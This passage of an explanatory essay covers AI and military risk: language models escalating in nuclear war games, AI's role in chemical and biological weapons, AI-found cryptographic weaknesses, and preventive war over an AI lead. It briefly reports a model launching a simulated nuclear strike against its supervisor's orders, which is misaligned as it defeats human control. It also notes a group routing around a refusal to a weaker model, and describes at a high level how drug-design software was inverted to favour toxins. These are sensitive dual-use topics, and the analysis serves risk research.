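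Wording had a limited effect on the models' choices. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. When they mentioned a nuclear strike, DeepSeek chose nuclear options 8 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 and GLM about 4 points more often. The other five models showed no significant change.

The country made a much larger difference. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear options was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. This is not necessarily a bias, since Pakistan does threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war. But the models seem most likely to recommend nuclear threats for North Korea, whose government may also be the least willing to limit AI's role in nuclear decisions. North Korea and Israel are the only nuclear powers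 that have not promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, and North Korea's small arsenal gives it more reason than most to automate.

The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether experts would choose nuclear threats more or less often than the models. The fixed options also leave out much of diplomacy. When the researchers allowed "none of the above" in a small sample, the models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. Scale AI built the benchmark with CSIS, and its *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the scores to rank models for nuclear decision support.

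### More realistic wars

Leo Keay thinks abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into how real wars would escalate. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, a British defence research institute, he describes simulations of an American war with China over Taiwan in 2030 and a war with both China and Russia in 2035. He gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier war games, requires it to weigh escalation against restraint, and repeats the process hundreds of times.

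The simulated leaders tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a regional war, not when their country faced collapse. They usually aimed a few weapons at military targets and did not go on to attack cities. Most of the wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining after severe damage, and using nuclear weapons did not reliably bring victory.

Keay sees this as a reason to use AI to explore how wars might escalate, so that leaders can see in advance which steps are hard to reverse. He notes that his exercises with human players suggested the same threshold for nuclear use. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had already given the model lessons from war games. His article also doesn't report how often nuclear weapons appeared, so readers can't compare his rate with Payne's.

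The two bodies of work agree more than their tone suggests. In both, the models use tactical nuclear weapons to avoid a conventional defeat and mostly stop before all-out war. The outcome Keay finds fairly reassuring is still a nuclear war, in which even a few weapons could kill more than ten thousand people if one of the military targets were a port next to a city.

### Does it matter if a human decides?

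No state plans to let a chatbot launch missiles, which is an obvious objection to all these games. Payne told Axios that nobody was handing over "the keys to missile silos", but that strategists already use models for advice and will do so more as the models improve. American officers could consult a model through Maven during the war with Iran.

A language model's advice can influence a decision before anyone recommends a launch. The model might summarise the intelligence, draw up three options for the president and estimate how the enemy would respond to each. If it tends to leave out concessions, as all three models Payne tested did, the president would still make the decision but may never see an option that gives the enemy a way to back down.

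Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overload them with information. AI's speed could also do harm. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that leaders in a crisis often need to see the opponent's perspective or slow events down until people are calmer, so a quick, unemotional adviser may lack what the situation requires.

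These are good reasons to take the games seriously, but the games don't test them. In most of the experiments a model decides alone. Officials advised by a model might accept its advice too readily because of automation bias, or they might dismiss a proposal to use nuclear weapons as absurd. A better experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their choices. Panda and Reddie would also keep humans as the players and have models write scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond and sort the notes afterwards.

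### What newer models have changed

Later tests have confirmed Rivera's basic finding that models can escalate without being told to. Fujimoto and Benz report that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including some that reason at length before answering. The extra reasoning did not solve the problem, and in some simulations a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

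Language models do not always escalate. GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's open-ended games, and League and Dawson's players avoided war until one side had an explicit goal. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the deadline effect occurs in other games or models.

Evidence on the models of late 2026 is very thin. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a personal blog post, describes a scenario in which a country can save 1,000 of its civilians only by striking a missile battery, which would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when it would kill Americans, and in 27 of 32 when it would kill Chinese civilians. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model from the same company, did not show this pattern, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker version of it.

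This is one informal test of a conventional strike, but it fits the benchmark's finding that the choice of country matters a great deal. It also suggests that results for one model may not apply even to others in the same family, so a military that thoroughly tests an adviser would have to repeat the tests for the next version.

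## AI and the design of chemical and biological weapons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug development company, normally used one of its programs to look for molecules that might treat a disease without poisoning the patient. The organisers of a Swiss conference on security threats asked the company how somebody could misuse such software. Fabio Urbina and colleagues tested this and published the result in 2022. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), they reversed one function so that the program rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. The program listed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including a known nerve agent and some that looked even more toxic.

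Programs of this kind generate molecules, score them and use the scores to generate better ones. The score normally rises with the predicted benefit and falls with the predicted toxicity. If toxicity raises the score instead, the same search leads to poisons, even with no new chemical knowledge added to the software.

The company made none of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods in cancer research, puts the computing time at under six hours, which works out to almost two candidates a second. The review argues that the experiment showed how easy it was to redirect the program, not how toxic the molecules were. A chemist who needed two weeks to make and test each candidate would take about 1,500 years to get through them all, so somebody would still have to judge which few were worth making.

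Urbina and colleagues briefed the White House's science office on their experiment, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. But von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, found the alarm about the experiment unreasonable because the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. This objection is strong for states. In 2018 Russian agents poisoned a former spy in Britain with a nerve agent from a family that Soviet chemists had invented decades earlier, without AI. A new poison would still be harder to control or detect, because inspectors, suppliers and detectors often work from lists of known ones.

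### Which stages AI shortens

A weapons programme has to design or choose an agent, make a little of it, test it, produce and store a lot of it, and deliver it. AI helps with some of these stages more than others.

AI shortens the design stage. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, asked a group of scientists to review the subject. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that AI already speeds up the search for ways to make a chemical and helps predict how toxic it will be. In biology, similar software designs new proteins, mostly for medicines. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that such tools could redesign known toxins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers missed many of them. The researchers did not make any of the toxins. The suppliers updated their software, which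 then caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers test specialised biology software, before releasing it, for the few abilities that could do the most harm. That seems sensible, because specialised tools do much of the design work, even though general chatbots get most of the public attention.

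Laboratory work is harder to speed up because it depends on manual skill, but automation could change this. In a "cloud laboratory", robots carry out experiments that customers order over the internet. A "self-driving" laboratory also uses AI to choose the next experiment. The OPCW's scientists cite a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations offering cloud laboratories, and they note that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research. They worry that inspectors who monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment may miss some activity if customers never handle either. But a cloud laboratory, unlike a secret one, can also record every order and refuse customers.

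Testing is even slower, because a government can't determine from predicted toxicity whether a substance will survive storage or work outdoors. There is little public evidence that AI has shortened this stage.

Chemical and biological weapons have proved hard to produce and deliver, even for well-funded groups with technical training. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, its own chemical plant and perhaps a billion dollars. Its biological attacks failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. A chatbot might have corrected some of the sect's mistakes, but it could not have done the dangerous work in the plant, where leaks made neighbours suspicious.

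The table shows why faster design saves less time than one might expect. The numbers are invented and describe a state starting from scratch.

| Stage | Years without AI | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 0.2 |
| Laboratory work and testing | 4 | 3 |
| Production and storage | 3 | 2.5 |
| Delivery | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6.7 |

In a ten-year programme with two years of design, making design ten times faster would save 1.8 years, and even instant design would leave eight years of work. Automated laboratories that halved the four-year second stage would save two years, more than the tenfold improvement in design. If these proportions are roughly right, governments should monitor automated laboratories at least as closely as lists of molecules.

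### A trial with 153 beginners

Most public worry concerns people without training. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its next models could significantly increase the risk of biological weapons, especially in the hands of people with little scientific expertise (Fortune, 2025). In the best test of this idea, conducted that summer and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They had to teach themselves a series of tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic code, using a harmless virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, while the rest had only the internet.

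AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, but chance could just barely explain that gap. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

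Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because copying a movement is easier than following a description of one. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't tell that the recommendations were wrong.

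This is only partly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few people did that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success slightly less likely, to 2.6. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

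Unlike terrorists, participants in the trial also didn't have to buy equipment, hide anything or join the steps into one process. But a determined group would have more time than the trial's eight weeks, and it would now have better models than the participants did.

### What the developers say about their own models

AI companies publish judgements of whether their models cross certain danger thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4, describing them as a precaution. By 2026 it had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whom Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower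 threshold and, with some uncertainty, that it had not crossed the higher one.

The first judgement seems to conflict with the trial, but it concerned models about a year newer than those in the trial. A company also has good reason to assume the worst when choosing safeguards, whereas a trial reports an average. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with models from late 2026, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter.

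Anthropic tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, by having expert teams use it on difficult problems, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, and most participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours available without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered.

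Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that the company hasn't made clear what score would have changed its conclusion, and doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the threshold used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and now requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to meet, and Anthropic both wrote it and judges whether its models meet it.

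The tests provide less information about chemical weapons. *Mind the Chemical Gap* criticises developers for measuring biological risk in detail while mostly neglecting chemistry. Biological tests are a poor substitute for chemical ones because a contagious virus multiplies by itself, while a chemical weapons programme has to manufacture every kilogram. A model that was dangerously good at designing viruses might hardly help with chemical manufacturing, or the reverse.

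Safeguards can also fail simply because they are not switched on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters had been missing from these chats for 11 months.

### Why evidence about beginners says little about states

A government's virologists already succeed at growing cells nearly every time, so they gain nothing if AI raises a beginner's chance of doing so from 55 to 69 per cent. A state programme may instead be held back by a shortage of ideas or top experts, production problems or the need for secrecy, or the state may have decided not to have one.

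The trial's finding that AI was of little use to beginners doesn't show that it is useless to states either. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. If a model recommended the wrong material a third of the time, a beginner would lose a month, but a specialist would lose only a few minutes. The same model could therefore save a specialist weeks of work even if it didn't help a beginner.

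According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company aimed most of its safeguards at novices because its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Even then, its rules covered states. In late 2025, Anthropic defined its next safety level partly as the ability to raise a second-tier state programme to the standard of a first-tier one. By mid-2026, Anthropic (2026) thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

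In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (summarised in Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). One group with ties to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work on making a virus spread more easily or cause more harm. Another researcher redesigned lethal toxins and asked Claude to keep their identity vague. In a separate 30-day search, the company found about 35 biological projects connected with what it called "adversarial state institutions". Most of the projects were ordinary civilian science.

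These cases don't prove that any state has a weapons programme. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder interviewed, notes that all the pathogens were current public health problems and that the American military also studies diseases that might affect its troops. Some of the researchers hid their location to get access to Claude, which could be a sign of secrecy or could mean that they wanted the best available tool and lived in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic did not name the scientists or their institutions, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, so outsiders can't check the cases.

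When Claude refused the first group's request, the group sent it to a different model with weaker safeguards. A state can run a downloadable model on its own computers, where no company can refuse or report its requests. Safeguards on commercial models are therefore a much better defence against small groups than against governments.

### Why armies have rarely used disease

If states have had the skill for decades, a lack of skill cannot explain why they have hardly ever used pathogens in war. The main reason seems to be that an army occupying the place it attacked with a contagious disease can catch the disease itself. When Japanese forces spread disease in the Chinese province of Zhejiang in 1942, they reportedly made thousands of their own soldiers ill. Infected enemies can also keep fighting for days before symptoms appear, so pathogens are useless to a commander who needs to take a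 position the same day.

Nuclear powers have even less reason to develop such weapons. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought nuclear weapons already deterred attacks and biological ones might help poorer countries catch up. Most states then joined a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its own programme, apparently in part because officials didn't believe the Americans had really stopped. Arms races can be unstable in this way when neither side can see into the other's laboratories. Koblentz's point that defensive research is hard to tell from offensive research suggests that AI could revive such suspicions, even if nobody is building weapons.

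Chemical weapons are easier to control than biological weapons, and states have used them more. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, even though the wind sometimes blew it back over the side that had released it. In the Second World War, both sides in Europe had large stocks but didn't use them on the battlefield, largely because they feared retaliation. Since then the victims have mostly been people who couldn't retaliate or protect themselves, such as Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers in the 1980s. According to Heydenrych in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, 193 countries have joined the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Yet Firstpost takes the use of these weapons in Syria and reports of their use in Ukraine as signs that they still appeal to states.

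So far, states with the skill to make chemical and biological weapons have had reasons to hold back. The groups with the fewest reasons for restraint, such as sects that want to kill everybody, have lacked that skill. AI would be most dangerous if it gave these groups the ability of a state. The trial suggests that the models of 2025 did not do this, at least for beginners.

### Could vaccines or better design remove the restraint?

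A government might feel freer to use a pathogen if its own people were immune. In theory, vaccination could protect them. If 90 per cent of a population took a vaccine that protected 95 per cent of recipients, only 14.5 per cent would remain vulnerable. A patient who would normally infect three others would then infect fewer than one on average (3 × 0.145, or about 0.4), and outbreaks would die out.

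But a government can't vaccinate most of its population in secret. Foreign scientists could get a dose and work out what it protects against. If the government vaccinated only its soldiers and leaders, it might keep the secret, but nearly everyone else would be exposed. The disease would also evolve as it spread through millions of people abroad. During the Covid-19 pandemic, variants appeared that infected many vaccinated people within about a year of the first vaccinations.

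AI may make vaccines quicker to design, which would help both the attacker to prepare and the victim to respond. The attacker's head start would matter less if other countries could produce their own vaccine in weeks. Testing and distributing vaccines would still take time on both sides.

In theory, AI could make pathogens more predictable, but nobody could check the prediction without releasing the disease. A disarming nuclear strike can't be rehearsed either, but generals at least know what a warhead does. The first real test of a new pathogen would be the attack itself, and a model's prediction would give a government little assurance that the disease would spare its own population. A reckless or desperate government might accept that risk, but not because AI had made the attack safe.

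The restraint is much weaker for toxins, which come from living things but don't spread from person to person. AI protein design is directly relevant to what a state might want here. In one of Anthropic's five cases, a state-funded scientist collected toxins from venomous animals and built software to optimise them, officially to find painkillers and antidepressants. Gounder points out that some of these toxins could also incapacitate people.

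Governments have wanted such substances before, for police work as well as war. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a sedative gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants held more than 800 people, and about 130 hostages died, nearly all of them from the gas. Better software might find a drug with a wider margin between the dose that sedates and the dose that kills, but it couldn't ensure that everyone in a crowded room inhaled the same amount.

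More research programmes would also mean more accidents, whatever governments intended. In 1979 a leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Another risk is that one person may have both the skill and the will to kill. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing a deadly pathogen to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, although some experts still doubt it. If the FBI was right, he had passed security checks and carried out the attack without help from AI.

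## Weapons laboratories, codebreaking and the fear of falling behind

Most governments have renounced chemical and biological weapons, but several run large research programmes on nuclear weapons, missiles and codebreaking. These programmes have begun to use AI. Rivals can rarely see how much the AI helps, so they may fear falling behind even if the research is slow. This fear can be dangerous in itself.

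### What the official programmes cover

In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to research. The department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025), which would require growth of about 7 per cent a year.

Genesis includes civilian research, although the Department of Energy, which runs it, also owns the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The order's six priority fields are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump executive order launches AI Genesis Mission*. The first projects, nearly 300 of them, cover energy, basic science and national security, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris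 Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The weapons laboratories also do civilian work under Genesis. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reports that two of them lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

The clearest case of declared weapons work is Aires Tide, a test vehicle from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear warheads. NNSA (2026) credits AI, supercomputers and 3D printing with getting it from design to flight testing on a "sharply compressed timeline" and at lower cost. Engineers use such vehicles to test components in flight, so Aires Tide is not a new warhead. NNSA also plans two supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission for classified weapons work and Vision mainly for open science (NNSA,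 2026).

Commercial models have reached the weapons laboratories too. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for researchers from all three laboratories. OpenAI described the nuclear part of this work as reducing the risk of war and securing nuclear materials. Anthropic worked with NNSA on software that detects when users ask its models for dangerous nuclear information. Neither announcement shows that a language model has helped to design a weapon, though any such help would probably be secret.

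China's government publishes much less. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI to speed up scientific discovery, but it is a civilian plan. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, had obtained advanced American chips despite export controls dating from 1997. Such chips can run weapons simulations or train AI, so the purchases don't show what the academy did with them.

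The United States and China can therefore each read the other's civilian research as military. China has an official policy of sharing technology between its companies and its armed forces, which makes American analysts suspicious of Chinese laboratories. Chinese analysts can point out that nuclear weapons laboratories take part in Genesis, and that the White House presents Genesis as a way to extend American technological dominance.

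### How much time faster design saves

The time a new weapon takes is roughly a sum:

total time = design + testing + production + training

Training here means the time soldiers need to learn to use the weapon. If design takes up a share *s* of the total time and AI makes it *k* times faster, the share of time saved is *s* × (1 − 1 ÷ *k*). In the ten-year chemical or biological programme imagined earlier, design took up a fifth of the total time, so making it ten times faster saved 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent.

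The figures in the table are invented.

| | Design | Testing | Production | Training | Total | Total with design ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New missile | 3 years | 5 years | 4 years | 3 years | 15 years | 12.3 years |
| Small drone | 6 months | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months | 18 months | 12.6 months |
| Codebreaking program | 10 months | 1 month | none | 1 month | 12 months | 3 months |

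Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of the production problem. About nine tenths of the money for the first American atomic bombs went into factories and the production of uranium and plutonium, not into designing the bombs. Today American law requires NNSA to be able to make 80 plutonium cores a year by 2030, and NNSA has admitted it will miss that date. AI can't quickly supply the missing buildings and trained machinists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites sceptics who apply this argument to the whole economy, since even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

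This calculation probably slightly understates AI's usefulness, because faster design can shorten the later stages. Suppose the missile's five years of testing consist of five one-year rounds, and better simulations make two of them unnecessary. That saves two years, nearly as much as the 2.7 years saved by faster design. A laboratory could also work on several designs at once, so a country could field more new weapons per decade even if each one takes as long as before.

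Software is the main exception to the limit, because it needs no factory and can improve weapons an army already owns. New software can improve a drone's target recognition or find submarines in data from existing sensors. Attacks on computer networks need little production either. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

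But some software still needs slow testing. A program that recognises vehicles must be shown to work in mud, snow and smoke, and a cyberattack may fail because the victim's network differs from the attacker's copy of it. Codebreaking is the least limited by slow testing. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code to see whether it recovers the secret keys. Checking a subtler result, such as a method that makes an attack somewhat faster, often still requires human experts.

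### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Most internet security relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, for example, uses the product of two huge prime numbers, and an eavesdropper would have to find the two primes. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem of this kind. A large quantum computer could solve both, so the American standards institute NIST has published "post-quantum" methods that rely on other mathematical problems.

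In July 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had found an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. The model took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The model also sped up an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*.

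On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects the country's secret networks, announced with two other offices that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat", although the NSA told operators of secret networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

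OpenAI and Anthropic gave a few more details in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings, are withholding their methods and the exact dates, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks.

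The statement doesn't name the affected methods. Soghoian (2026) collects the clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company the government had briefed, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was "broken". But Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

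"Broken" may mean less than it seems to. The best published attack on the elliptic curve P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take around ten trillion years on a machine that did a billion billion steps a second. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if somebody found an attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but the same machine would still need 40,000 years to carry it out. An attack that took 2⁸⁰ steps would need two weeks. Outsiders can't tell where on this scale the new findings lie. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

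It is also unclear whether the NSA asked the companies to stop. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI work on cryptography at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the report, adds that the NSA was considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. The companies' statement doesn't mention a pause, and VandeHei couldn't establish whether all of them had complied. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reports that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December.

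A pause could either help or hinder a rival. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and noted estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind. If Chinese laboratories are working on the same problems, two months would use up most of that lead. But intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the American results, and a pause would leave fewer results to steal.

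Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics. History only partly supports this claim. In the 1970s IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish it until about 1990. A similar secret may not last nearly as long once several countries have models that can search for the same weakness. Soghoian also considers it a key question whether the NSA already knew about the new weaknesses, and the IBM example shows that it could have known for years.

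The military value is uncertain too. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several common methods, none of which is currently approved for American national security systems. If the weaknesses are in those methods, the secret networks that follow the rules may be fairly safe, while power companies, foreign governments and any contractors that still use them are more exposed.

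Defenders, unlike attackers, are limited by hardware. They have to replace programs and sometimes equipment in millions of places, and a presidential order from June gives American agencies until 2035 to finish. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. Replacement also does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later.

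Codebreaking could calm a crisis if it let a government read its rival's orders and see that no attack was coming. But if the rival suspected that its orders were being read, it might fear that its command network was no longer secure, and it would have no wreckage or satellite photographs from which to judge how badly the network was compromised.

### When a declining state prefers war

A state in Ellsberg's table strikes because it thinks an attack is imminent. In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later, even if nobody is about to attack it. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why the two sides may fail to reach a bargain instead. The rising state can offer generous terms today, but it can't credibly promise to keep offering them once it is stronger.

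Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in each period, such as control of a territory, and the winner of a war keeps it for ever. The declining state has a chance *p*₁ of winning now and *p*₂ of winning in the next period. It values the next period at *d* times the present one, and a war costs it *c*. It prefers war now if:

*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d* × (*p*₂ ÷ (1 − *d*) − *c*)

The left side is the value of fighting now. The 1 on the right is everything, the most the rival could concede today. The rest of the right side is the value of fighting in the next period, because a stronger rival doesn't need to offer more than that.

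With *d* = 0.9, *c* = 1 and *p*₁ = 0.6, fighting now is worth 6 − 1 = 5. If *p*₂ will be 0.4, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 3.7, so the state fights. If *p*₂ will be 0.55, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (5.5 − 1) = 5.05, so the state waits. It fights only if *p*₂ will be below about 0.544. No intelligence agency can forecast a rival's strength that precisely, so two governments with the same facts could reach opposite conclusions. AI makes the forecast harder because nobody can count it like aircraft or missiles.

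The formula understates how much the cost of war matters, because its right side assumes that the state would fight a later war even if *c* were very high. The state could instead give in and get nothing. With that option included, war in the first example stops being worthwhile when *c* reaches 5, half the value of holding the territory for ever. A nuclear war would cost most governments more than that, which is the main reason to doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over a lead in AI.

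Governments have reacted to decline in different ways. German generals in 1914 feared that Russia would be too strong to beat by about 1917, and some historians think this made them more willing to go to war. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but decided against it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives further reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss a decisive lead in AI as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. But the paper points out that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if it thought a rival was about to become dominant. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, which would give a government that feared falling behind in AI another reason to fight over the already disputed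 island.

### Deterring a lead by threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative to preventive war in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt, and that the threat of sabotage can deter states from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

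The sabotage would start with spying and could move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model. If these failed, a state could attack power plants or bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree on what would provoke each step and to build data centres far from cities. They think the threat is realistic because the largest data centres are easy to find and need enormous amounts of electricity and cooling.

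Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). One difficulty is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is visible and its meaning is obvious, but a company training a chatbot and a government seeking dominance may use the same building and chips. Progress can also come from a better algorithm, which satellites can't see. If a state doesn't know which projects its rivals will tolerate, the threat of sabotage may not deter it.

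Sabotage may also achieve too little. Suppose a state has a 12-month lead, and a cyberattack has an even chance of setting it back four months. The state would expect to lose two months and still be ten months ahead, so it would probably continue its work. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly wrote, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them and later installed many more.

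Bombing would do more damage, but a nuclear power might retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. The comparison with the Cold War also fails, because under mutual assured destruction a state can wait without losing its power to retaliate. A state that plans to stop its rival's AI has to act before the rival pulls ahead, so waiting weakens its threat, which makes a crisis less stable.

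A defender of the proposal can reply that sabotage doesn't have to be certain to make racing less attractive, and that states will spy on and hack one another's AI projects anyway, so agreeing on limits in advance would be safer. This seems right about cyberattacks, which states already use against each other without going to war. But a state that expects cyberattacks has good reason to hide its projects or move them underground, and its rivals would then know even less about how far ahead it was.

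### How long a lead lasts

Rivals have usually caught up with new weapons. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outclassed every older one, including Britain's own. Germany launched its first comparable ship two years later. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, a lead that Soviet spies shortened by passing on details of the American design. Being the only country with the bomb did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

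A victim can also close the gap without copying the weapon. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma cipher machines on its Atlantic submarines. This stopped the Allies from reading those submarines' messages for about ten months, even though the Germans didn't know that anyone had been reading them. Fearon expects something similar with nuclear forces, and thinks cheap countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligent AI. Other sceptics expect espionage to erode any lead in AI.

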